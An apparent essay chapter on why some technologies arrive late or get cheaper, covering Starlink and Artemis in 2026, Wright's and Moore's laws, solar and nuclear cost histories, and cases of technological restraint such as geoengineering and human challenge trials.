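SpaceX could fly this often because it created its own demand. Its satellite internet service, Starlink, had about 11,100 satellites in orbit in October 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%*). Each satellite lasts about five years, so maintaining the fleet takes over 2,000 new ones a year. SpaceX put 2,213 tonnes into orbit in its 2025 financial year, of which only 312 tonnes, or 14%, were for outside customers. Nearly all the rest was Starlink satellites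 and test flights.

The money comes from people who want an internet connection. Starlink's subscribers paid an average of $69 a month in the third quarter of 2026, down from $99 in 2023, as SpaceX sold cheaper plans in more countries (CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). SpaceX's connectivity business, which is mostly Starlink, took in $5.2 billion that quarter and made a $2.4 billion operating profit (Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*). Its space business, which includes launches for customers, took in $1.8 billion.

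These profits also help SpaceX develop rockets that customers do not yet pay for. It spent $3 billion on Starship in 2025, three quarters of what its space business earned that year, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). The Saturn V never had this kind of support, because no business needed it. Starlink has made launches cheaper, but it doesn't need astronauts and hasn't given anyone a commercial reason to live on the Moon.

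### Artemis and Starship in late 2026

Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, made its first crewed flight in April 2026. Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon and back without landing. It was the first American lunar mission in more than fifty years (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *What's next for NASA?*).

NASA had planned to land people on the Moon with its next mission, Artemis III, but in February 2026 it changed the mission to a rehearsal in Earth orbit. The astronauts are due to practise docking with test versions of two competing lunar landers, one from SpaceX and one from Blue Origin. NASA now plans this flight for 2027 and a landing with Artemis IV in 2028 (NASA, 2026). It will choose the lander as late as possible.

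Neither lander is ready. *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026) reports that NASA hired SpaceX in 2021 to have a lander flying by 2024, so a three-year schedule has grown to about seven years. Blue Origin's lander has not flown, and one of the company's rockets exploded in May 2026 and destroyed its Florida launch site, according to CNN's *‘The most complicated launch campaign ever’* (2026).

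SpaceX's lander is a version of Starship, a two-stage rocket whose stages are both meant to return for reuse. Starship first reached orbit in September 2026. On its next flight, in November, the upper stage circled the Earth 14 times, released 26 Starlink satellites and returned to Texas, where arms on the launch tower caught it. It was the first upper stage to be caught at its launch site after returning from orbit. But the booster shut down its engines early on the way back after a low-fuel alarm, and SpaceX lost it in the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX had caught boosters on three earlier flights, but it has yet to recover both stages from the same flight.

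SpaceX's catch is real progress, but the Shuttle also came back from orbit and flew again. It could not do so quickly and cheaply, and Starship has not yet shown that it can. To reach the Moon, Starship also has to refuel in orbit from other Starships by transferring very cold liquid methane and oxygen, which nobody has done yet. SpaceX expects to try this early in 2027 and to attempt a landing without a crew late that year, which leaves little room for failure before 2028. NASA's safety advisers are concerned that each company has to complete only one uncrewed landing before astronauts go, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA*.

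As during Apollo, the government is the main buyer of human spaceflight, and its motive is a race. China plans to land people on the Moon by 2030, and NASA wants to return before China gets there (CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*). But NASA received only about 0.35% of federal spending in 2025, according to The Planetary Society's *NASA Budget*, less than a twelfth of its share in 1966. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting the agency's budget by 24%, and Congress rejected nearly all of the cut.

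Artemis nevertheless has an advantage that Apollo lacked. If the government cancelled it, SpaceX would still want Starship for launching satellites. A later president who wanted to go to the Moon could hire a rocket that was already flying, whereas anyone who wanted to return in 1980 would have had to restart Saturn V production.

### Late or wrong?

The 1969 plans called for a lunar base in the 1970s and people on Mars by 2000, and neither happened. Supporters of human spaceflight could argue that the planners were only too early, as people were with video calls, and that Artemis and Starship are now working toward the same goals.

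Planners thought that reusing rockets would make launches cheaper. It did, but more than thirty years later than they had hoped, and the space station was late too.

It is misleading to call people on the Moon and Mars a "late" technology, because the United States lost some of its ability to send them. In 1990 it was further from landing people on the Moon than it had been in 1970, because it no longer made the rocket or the lander and many of the engineers had moved on. Laptops and electric cars, by contrast, kept improving while their supporters waited. Progress in human spaceflight resumed because of a Chinese space programme and a market for satellite internet, neither of which was part of the 1969 plans. If the Chinese programme had been smaller or Starlink less popular, the wait could have been much longer.

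Another defense of the planners is that their forecast was never tested, because the government never provided the money. That is fair to the engineers, though even they listed unsolved problems, such as the effect on the body of a 500- to 600-day flight. But readers of a forecast want to know what will happen, which also depends on whether the project is funded. Suppose the engineers had an 80% chance of reaching Mars by 2000 if they got the money, and a 10% chance of getting it. The chance of reaching Mars was then 8%. An expert on rockets could have been right about the 80% and still misled everyone who didn't ask how likely the funding was.

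Artemis could make the 1969 planners look better if it leads to the lunar base NASA wants to build in the 2030s. A landing in 2028 would not be enough, since Apollo made six landings before its money ran out. Getting Congress to pay for a base once the race with China is over will be harder than landing.

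## Why some technologies keep getting cheaper

SpaceX made launches cheaper partly by flying often, which spread its fixed costs over more flights. Making a product in large numbers also gives engineers and workers more chances to improve how they make it. Some technologies have kept getting cheaper for half a century, long enough to turn a disappointment into a success, while others of the same age have not become cheaper at all.

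### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published a study of what aeroplanes cost to build. He noticed that the cost fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. In symbols, Wright's law is

c(x) = c₀ x^(−b),

where x is the number of units made so far, c₀ is the cost of the first one, c(x) is the unit cost after x units, and b measures how quickly the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage saved with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b).

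At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. Ten doublings raise cumulative production about a thousandfold and cut the unit cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its starting level. A product whose first unit cost $1,000 would then cost about $107.

Each doubling of total production requires making as many units as were made before it. A factory that makes 100 units a year doubles its total in the second year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. Production therefore has to grow exponentially for the cost to keep falling by the same percentage every year. Only 13 Saturn V rockets flew, which is fewer than four doublings, so NASA had little chance to learn how to make them cheaply.

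*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. Later researchers applied his formula to products such as transistors, whose design changed completely. For these products, the learning rate also includes the effects of research, bigger factories and new materials.

### Moore's law

Moore's law was originally about the number of components on a chip, but researchers also use the name for a general pattern in which a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced. Wright's law instead ties the fall in cost to cumulative production. If Wright's law is right, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying a lot of it, whereas under Moore's law it could get the same price by waiting.

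It is hard to tell from past data whether Wright's law or Moore's law is right. Suppose a product has a learning rate of 20% and its cumulative production doubles every two years. Its cost then falls by 20% every two years, or about 11% a year, as it would under a Moore's law with that rate. More generally, if cumulative production grows at a constant rate g and cost falls at a constant rate m, both laws fit the data, with the exponent b in Wright's law equal to m/g. The researcher Devendra Sahal noticed this in 1979.

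Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. If growth slowed so that production took four years to double, the cost would fall by about 5% a year under Wright's law but still by 11% under Moore's. Such changes are hard to find in the data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that cumulative production grows smoothly even when yearly production jumps around, because one unusual year makes little difference to a total built up over decades.

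### Forecasting from past data only

A formula that fits past prices well may still forecast badly. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past year, then compared its forecasts with the actual costs in later years. One formula, which combined Wright's law and Moore's law, fitted the past well but forecast so poorly that they left it out of the final comparison. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind.

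Nagy and his co-authors found that the square root of the forecast error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew by about 2.5% a year. The error in the cost itself can be much larger than 2.5%. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of five (0.4 to 11 cents).

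These tests also favored Wright's law, because it predicts cost from production and researchers usually supply the actual production figures. Lafond and colleagues did this for 51 technologies and still found Wright's law only slightly better than Moore's. A forecaster would have to predict production too, and errors there could easily erase the small lead.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust a forecast based on Moore's law. They collected 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. From only six years of prices at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average trend plus a random shock, and later shocks don't cancel earlier ones. The average squared error is then about

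K² (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks piling up. The second comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, which matters more the further ahead one looks.

With five past changes (m = 5), the expression in brackets is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead, so the typical error, which is proportional to the square root of that expression, grows about ninefold. With 33 past changes, the twenty-year error is over 40% smaller. The actual squared errors were about twice what this formula gives because good and bad years tend to come in runs, and Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this.

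"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" recommends forecasting a range of costs with probabilities instead of a single number. The forecast is a bell curve for the logarithm of the cost, so the upper and lower limits of a range are found by multiplying and dividing the middle forecast by the same factor. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper every year. For 2030, the paper's formula gives a middle forecast of roughly $0.15 per watt, a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.20, and a 5% chance that panels will be no cheaper than in 2013.

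The same method gives a middle forecast for 2023 of about 34 cents, in 2020 dollars. The actual figure was 26 cents (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*). This is a good result, but the forecast range was so wide that the actual figure was likely to fall within it. Across all 53 technologies, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast more than about eleven years ahead, but few price records were long enough to test this properly.

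### Small units and simple designs

Learning rates vary widely. The table converts estimates by Lafond and colleagues into yearly percentages.

| Technology | Yearly growth of cumulative production | Yearly fall in cost | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 39% | 44% |
| Solar panels | 37% | 11% | 23% |
| Aluminium | 10% | 2% | 13% |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 4% | 5% |
| Milk | 0.7% | 2% | 83% |

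Cumulative production of wind turbines grew faster than that of solar panels, but the cost of turbines fell only about a third as fast. One likely reason is that turbines are much larger. A gigawatt of capacity takes one large nuclear reactor or 2.5 million 400-watt solar panels. A manufacturer that makes millions of identical panels can try a change and see the result within days, while the builders of a reactor may wait years to try again, on a different site and with a different crew.

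*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies ranging from tiny devices to whole power stations and found that those with smaller units generally had higher learning rates. The relationship was just as strong after removing the savings that come from building bigger units. Nuclear power and the equipment that removes sulphur from power-station exhaust had the lowest learning rates, and both got more expensive with experience. But these are simple correlations, and unit size alone accounted for only about a third of the variation in learning rates.

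The design of a product also affects whether it keeps getting cheaper. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney et al., 2009) models a technology as a set of components, some of which affect each other. An engineer picks one component and redesigns it, along with every component that depends on it. The new costs are random, and the engineer keeps the new design only if the redesigned components cost less in total.

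If a component already costs a tenth of what it did originally, and a new version is equally likely to cost anything between zero and the original amount, the new version has a one in ten chance of being cheaper. If three such components have to change together, the chance that their combined cost falls is only about one in 200. Improvement therefore slows much sooner when components depend on one another.

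If the number of attempts rises in proportion to production, costs in this model follow Wright's law with b = 1/(dγ), where d is the number of components that have to change together and γ is the difficulty of improving a single component. If γ is 1, the learning rate is 50% when each component can change alone, 21% when three have to change together, and 7% when ten do.

In this model, how quickly a product gets cheaper depends less on the number of parts than on how many affect each other. A memory chip has billions of transistors, but it repeats one simple pattern and has become cheaper very quickly. The model also implies that costs could fall faster if a product were redesigned so that engineers could improve one part without changing the others. It explains why learning rates could differ, but d and γ are hard to measure for a real product, so it is not yet much use for predicting a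 new product's learning rate.

### Solar power after the disappointment

Solar power once looked like a failure. In 1979 President Carter set a goal of getting 20% of American energy from the sun and other renewable sources by 2000. In 2000, solar panels supplied well under 0.1% of the country's electricity.

Solar panels got cheaper for decades. Farmer and Lafond put the 1956 price at $256 per watt, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013, the price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. If the price falls 23% with each doubling of cumulative production, a drop that large takes about 29 doublings.

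A steady fall of this kind can go almost unnoticed for decades. A technology that costs 100 times too much to compete and gets 12% cheaper every year needs 36 years to become competitive. After 18 years it is still ten times too expensive, and someone who looks only at sales will conclude that it has failed. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that solar electricity became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1957 and 2005, and another ten times cheaper after that. It became competitive with coal only during the second fall.

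Solar panels kept selling through the decades when they were expensive because some buyers would pay almost any price. Satellites were the first practical use, beginning with Vanguard I in 1958, because they couldn't connect to a power grid. Remote telephone relays and pocket calculators followed. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high payments for solar electricity, which created a mass market before panels could compete without subsidies.

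Installation got cheaper too. Since the data begin in 2000, the cost of everything other than the panel, such as wiring, labour and permits, has fallen about as fast as the cost of the panel itself, roughly 12% a year. Baumgärtner and Farmer find this remarkable, and it matters because in many countries these items now cost more than the panels. Their middle forecast is that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. (These figures don't include storing electricity for the night.)

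The $8 forecast uses Moore's law. If solar and wind kept growing at their current pace, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. With slower growth, Wright's law gives $12 to $15. The two laws would finally give different forecasts, but the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either one.

Baumgärtner and Farmer also argue that China deserves little credit for cheap solar power. They attribute a factor of 5 in the price fall to China and divide it by the total factor of 10,000 to get 0.05%. This understates China's part, because cost reductions multiply. In Wright's law each halving of the cost counts equally, and on that scale a factor of 5 is about 17% of the total fall. China's contribution also came at the end, when each further reduction brought in far more buyers.

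Energy planners were slow to accept the trend. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 projections from the models that climate scientists use, and 85% of the solar projections were above their middle forecast. Many of the models' starting prices were out of date, and correcting them removed most of the gap.

### The technologies missing from the data

Solar power offers some hope that other disappointing technologies will recover, but researchers study cost curves mainly for products that lasted. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data, which excluded any product that vanished after five. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their data come from published cost curves and are not a representative sample. Thirteen of Farmer and Lafond's original 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize, showed no clear fall in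 cost.

Farmer and Lafond can reply that they only meant to study technologies that were improving. They repeated their test on random halves of the data and got similar results, but both halves came from the same group of survivors, so this check cannot show what the results would have been with the failures included. Cost curves are useful for judging how far an existing decline will continue, but much less so for judging whether a new product will start to get cheaper.

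### Does making more lower the cost?

Falling costs can also increase production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Or both may change for a third reason, such as progress in another industry. The learning rate for milk, for example, is misleading. Cumulative milk production grew by only 0.7% a year, so it takes about a century to double. Under Wright's formula, all the progress of that century (measured here by performance instead of cost) is attributed to a single doubling. Better breeding and feed are more plausible explanations than practice at producing milk.

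The best evidence that production lowers costs comes from the Second World War. The US government ordered weapons because it needed them, whether or not they were getting cheaper. Output also rose and then fell, which makes it possible to separate the effect of experience from that of time, as INET Oxford explains in a seminar announcement. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) attribute about half of the fall in costs to growing experience and half to progress that would have happened anyway.

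If the same split applied to solar panels, a subsidy that sped up production would lower costs by only about half as much as Wright's law implies. But wartime factories had guaranteed customers and were under intense pressure to raise output, so the split may be different in peacetime.

### When the fall stops

Costs can also stop falling when one part of a product does not get cheaper. Suppose half of a product's cost falls by 20% with each doubling and the other half stays the same. After ten doublings the total is 55% of what it was, compared with 11% if the whole cost had fallen at that rate, and further doublings can never bring it below 50%.

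Baumgärtner and Farmer think wind power is approaching such a floor. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the cost of installing them has not fallen on average in almost three decades. Manufacturers made wind power cheaper largely by building bigger turbines, which are harder to install. They forecast that wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never much less than $35, so it would end up several times more expensive than solar.

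Coal power has a similar limit, because cheaper power stations cannot bring its total cost below the cost of the fuel. Fuel makes up about 40% of the total, and the price of coal, after inflation, was about the same in the early 2010s as in 1890.

Farmer and Lafond reply that their data include several trends that broke, and that their forecast ranges were wide enough to cover the resulting errors. That is a good reason to use their ranges, but a forecaster who knows that part of a product has stopped getting cheaper should forecast each part's cost separately.

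### Cheaper than what, and for whom?

A low cost helps only if people want the product and have no better alternative. 3D printers may keep getting cheaper and manufacturers may still choose moulds. Under Wright's law, costs keep falling only if each drop in price attracts enough buyers to pay for the next doubling of cumulative production.

Demand is harder to extrapolate than cost. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar power would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if its past growth continued, but they warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from its trend. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The price of panels fell slightly faster than Farmer and Lafond's middle forecast, while use grew far more slowly than the trend.

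Some recent forecasts apply Wright's law to products that hardly anyone has bought yet. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses it to estimate how much repeated production would lower the cost of magnets and lasers for fusion power plants. It treats the learning rate as uncertain, which is sensible because nobody has built a commercial fusion plant. Even a correct learning rate would not predict how many plants customers will order.

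*From Sputnik to Starship* uses much more data and finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law very closely. Its central forecast is that the cost will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. By a rough calculation, that means the cost would more than halve with each doubling of cumulative payload, a much faster decline than for solar panels. The forecast assumes that payload continues to grow by 13.3% a year. Most of what SpaceX launches is Starlink satellites, so the cost of reaching orbit in 2040 may depend on demand for satellite internet.

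## When a working technology is held back

Nuclear reactors worked, and France still gets about 70% of its electricity from them, but they spread far less than American planners in the 1960s expected. Solar panels got cheaper as companies made more of them, while nuclear plants got more expensive. Supporters of nuclear power tend to blame regulators and protesters, and critics tend to blame the technology. Forecasters need to know who is right because a technology that people chose to hold back could return when they change their minds, but one that wasn't worth the money has to improve first.

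### What "too cheap to meter" meant

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Defenders of nuclear power often say that he meant fusion, which his agency was then studying in secret, rather than fission, which existing nuclear plants use. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. When radio reporters asked Strauss days after the speech about power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors, he repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". A year later he called fusion a very long-range prospect.

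Strauss had told the writers he was speaking for himself. The power companies disliked the phrase, and the president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it a myth at the time, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel accounts for $20 of a $100 bill, free fuel still leaves $80 to pay for the power station, the wires and the staff.

In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission planned for a thousand American nuclear plants by 2000, according to *The axis of US decline*. The country had about a hundred reactors in 2000.

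### What reactors cost

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) compares the "overnight" costs of 107 American plants, meaning their construction costs without interest. It estimates a learning rate of −115%, so the cost of a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Because this average could hide progress on individual designs, the paper also looks separately at the four standard designs that the United States had built in quantity. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

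France had much better conditions for learning. One national utility ordered reactors in large batches, used few designs and worked under stable rules. It connected about 50 gigawatts to the grid in the 1980s alone. But *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found that French reactors also became more expensive and took longer to build.

| Reactor size | Number built | Years of construction | Average time to build |
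|---|---|---|---|
| 900 MW | 34 | 1971–1987 | 63–67 months |
| 1,300 MW | 20 | 1977–1993 | 78–90 months |
| 1,500 MW | 4 | 1984–1999 | 126 months |

Adjusted for inflation, a kilowatt of capacity cost about 4,200 francs in 1974, 7,000 in 1984 and 14,500 for the last four reactors. Grubler had to infer these figures from yearly spending because nobody had published the cost of each reactor. The French audit office did so in 2012, and its figures suggest that the cost at most roughly doubled. Costs did rise, but probably by less than Grubler's factor of 3.5.

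Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, objected that researchers had generalized from two countries. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group where two of the three worked, reports that costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and fell steadily in South Korea. South Korea began with large imported reactors, and a single company designed, built and ran all its plants.

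Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, answered that overnight costs are the wrong measure because they exclude interest. Suppose two plants each cost $5,000 per kilowatt overnight, and the builders spend the money evenly and pay 8% interest. The plant that takes five years to build costs about $6,100 per kilowatt by the time it opens, and the one that takes twelve costs about $8,200. Eash-Gates and colleagues add that independently verified cost data from South Korea are largely missing. South Korea is still fairly good evidence that costs do not have to rise, but the size of its success is uncertain.

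### Why they became so expensive

*Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, attributes the high cost of American nuclear power mainly to safety rules. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The rules also kept changing during construction, so crews had to redo finished work.

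French costs rose under much more stable rules, though, and Grubler thinks safety improvements played only a small part. He puts more weight on the move to larger reactors, the wish to use French components, and a final, entirely new design that made earlier experience less useful. He cites an estimate that French costs rose by 4.4% a year after inflation between 1974 and 1984, compared with 10–15% in Germany and especially the United States. Over ten years, costs multiply by about 1.5 at 4.4% a year and by about 3.1 at 12%. On these figures, conditions in the United States roughly doubled the cost on top of an increase that France had too, and regulation was probably a large part of those conditions.

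*Project management.* Eash-Gates and colleagues split the cost of a standard American nuclear plant into 61 items and found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Poor management can raise these costs, but so can changes to safety rules, which create work for engineers and supervisors. In 1988, a government database listed the spread of regulations first among the causes, along with redesign, rework and low morale. The 72% figure therefore doesn't show how much of the increase came from bad management and how much from bad regulation.

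Other evidence better separates the effect of safety rules from other causes of rising costs. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of the increase. Workers at recent plants have also been up to thirteen times less productive than the industry expected. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida had the same regulator as other American plants and was under construction during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, yet it took only six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

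Lang (2017) finds that nuclear power's costs were falling quickly until the late 1960s and calculates that it could now cost about a tenth as much if the early trends had continued. Those trends are a weak basis for the estimate because the early data include small demonstration reactors, which are expensive for their size, and some of the first large American plants, which manufacturers sold at a loss. Lost construction experience does help explain later cost overruns. The Vogtle expansion in Georgia, one of only two American nuclear projects to start construction since 1990, was supposed to cost $14 billion but cost more than $30 billion.

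Cheaper alternatives can hold back a working technology. AI Impacts quotes 2020 estimates by the investment bank Lazard that put electricity from a new American reactor at $129–198 per megawatt-hour, compared with $44–73 for natural gas, $26–54 for onshore wind and $29–42 for large solar farms. Wind and solar are less dependable, so the comparison overstates their advantage. AI Impacts also considers what nuclear power would cost if Americans could build reactors for about a quarter of the price, as South Koreans do. Construction makes up about 80% of the cost of nuclear power, so $150 per megawatt-hour would fall to 150 × (0.2 + 0.8/4), or $60.

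At $60, nuclear power would be cheaper than most coal power but no cheaper than gas. AI Impacts estimates that replacing coal with nuclear for a fifth of American electricity would save $16 billion a year and prevent thousands of deaths from air pollution, while replacing gas would save hardly any money. Regulation and construction problems made nuclear power expensive, and once gas was cheap, an American utility that cared only about its own costs had little reason to fight for reactors.

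### The present revival

Demand for nuclear power has since picked up. Heinberg (2026), in *Small Modular Nuclear Reactors are a Dead End*, concedes that far more Americans approve of nuclear power than a decade or two ago, that Bill Gates and Amazon are investing in small reactors, and that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has left governments desperate for alternatives to oil. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had shut in 2019 because it was losing money.

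AI companies want a further 5 to 50 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2028, according to Guerra and Khlaaf, two critics of the plans. The top of that range is as much as France connected in the 1980s, so it is almost certainly unachievable by then. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that the nuclear revival almost exclusively serves AI. That seems too strong, since governments care about energy security with or without data centres, but part of the demand does depend on AI companies continuing to grow.

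Smaller units have tended to have higher learning rates, so small reactors are a sensible response to the history of large ones. But published forecasts for nuclear power assume learning rates of only 1% to 10%, with small reactors near the top. Even at 10%, the cost halves only after the total number of reactors built has doubled between six and seven times, to nearly a hundred times the starting number. The revival has brought nuclear power new customers and money, but Western companies have yet to show that they can build reactors cheaply.

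### Geoengineering

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology that someone had strong reasons to pursue. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts studies a narrower group of cases, where somebody could have expected to gain a lot but held off because of harms that would not directly affect them. It has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials.

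AI Impacts examined a form of geoengineering that would put fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. It puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Most of that benefit would go to people who weren't paying. A large country might gain about $10 billion a year, which makes it the most likely funder. A coastal city has less reason to pay because it could build flood defences for the same money or less, and an oil company would risk a public backlash.

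Opponents stopped geoengineering long before any government had to decide on it. Researchers treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers a year until the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments have remained difficult because most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, funders follow their advice, and environmental groups campaign against individual tests. AI Impacts counts two serious attempts at stratospheric experiments between 2010 and 2023, neither of which took place. Governments are unwilling to use an untested method, and opponents can argue against tests because nobody has shown the method to be safe.

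The technical barrier is low. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* describes how a start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022. But geoengineering could shift rainfall or damage the ozone layer, and stopping it suddenly could bring the warming back quickly. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* describes coming to doubt even the research after deciding that climate change had so far done only marginal harm to human societies. So some informed people reject geoengineering on its merits, and AI Impacts' figure of trillions is an estimate of what it might be worth if it worked well.

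### Human challenge trials

In a normal vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect a small number of volunteers. This can give an answer in about two months. More than 38,000 people offered to take part in such trials for COVID-19, but researchers ran one only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

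AI Impacts (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have brought the COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months, saving the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. The study's second method gives only 20,000 lives. Both estimates assume that researchers could have finished preparing for the trials by July 2020, about six months after scientists published the virus's genome. According to the study, preparation normally takes 12 to 18 months and could take as few as eight. Preparation time was therefore an obstacle as well as ethics, and the trials may have saved less than two months.

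Drug companies had billions of dollars to gain from an earlier launch, but ethics boards could block the trials. A board gets blamed if a trial it approves kills a volunteer, but gets little credit if the trial saves thousands of people. AI Impacts calls this "asymmetric justice". Challenge trials are run for diseases such as malaria and influenza, but PharmaVoice reports only about 30 new ones a year, or 2% of infectious-disease trials.

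### The lessons AI Impacts drew

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can outweigh very large benefits, especially when regulators enforce them. Scientists have the most influence early on, when a field is small enough for a few respected people to open or close it. Restrictions on use slow development, because a technology that nobody uses does not get cheaper or safer. Regulators also find it easier to say no when they don't share in the gains.

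The essay also gives the best reason to doubt these lessons, which is that it's unclear who could have captured the value. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone, so no company can charge for it. Vaccine makers might have sold about as many doses two months later. If nobody stood to gain the trillions, turning them down took less restraint than the totals imply. Three hand-picked cases also can't show how common restraint is, for the same reason that a list of famous flops can't show how often technologies fail.

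### Maas's collection

The researcher Matthijs Maas gives a much longer list in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). It includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust" weapons, a Soviet precursor of the internet, a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. Maas claims that many people at the time thought such technologies were inevitable. He adds that the list is probably too short, since historians rarely write about machines nobody built, and people who hear of one tend to assume it could never have worked.

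The point about missing cases is persuasive. The claim about inevitability needs more support, because the essay quotes nobody from the time who thought any of these technologies was inevitable. Maas also includes delays with very different causes, such as political infighting, mistaken beliefs about the law, and ideas that nobody had thought of. He acknowledges that some projects ended because people thought them too costly or unworkable. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and long-range missiles took over much of their role. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are stronger cases, because several of those states could have built a bomb, although some had a powerful ally's protection as a substitute.

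Early electric cars are the weakest example. They sold about as well as petrol cars in the United States around 1900, and Maas attributes their decline to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. But touring needs range, which the lead-acid batteries of the time could not provide. Electric cars were also more expensive. By 1912 an electric roadster cost about $1,750, compared with about $650 for a petrol car. More popular electric cars might have attracted more battery research, but battery makers had other customers, including telephone exchanges and submarines, and decades of work for them did not produce a battery good enough for touring.

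### Telling restraint from lack of merit

To separate these cases, it helps to ask whether people who knew the technology well still wanted it at its real cost, and whether it came back when the barrier fell.

Electric cars came back when lithium-ion batteries became good and cheap. California's quotas had failed to bring them back sooner, which suggests that the battery had been the main barrier.

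Germany's last reactors were a clear case of restraint. Their owners had already paid to build them, so the only remaining cost was running them, which Lazard puts at about $29 per megawatt-hour for existing American plants. The government still closed them in April 2023. A study cited by AI Impacts found that closing half of Germany's reactors added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, while avoiding about $0.2 billion a year in waste and accident risk.

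New American reactors are harder to judge, because their cost partly reflects the rules that held them back. Comparisons with France and South Korea, which have different rules, suggest that the United States made an expensive technology much more expensive. Nobody knows the full drawbacks of geoengineering, because they include side effects that only experiments could measure.

If buyers come back soon after a ban on a technology ends, the ban was probably what had stopped them. If they don't, the evidence is less clear, because the technology may have lacked merit, or the ban may have lasted so long that the factories closed and the engineers retired. A German government that wanted its nuclear reactors back, for example, would find many of them partly dismantled.

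## What makes a technology inevitable or contingent

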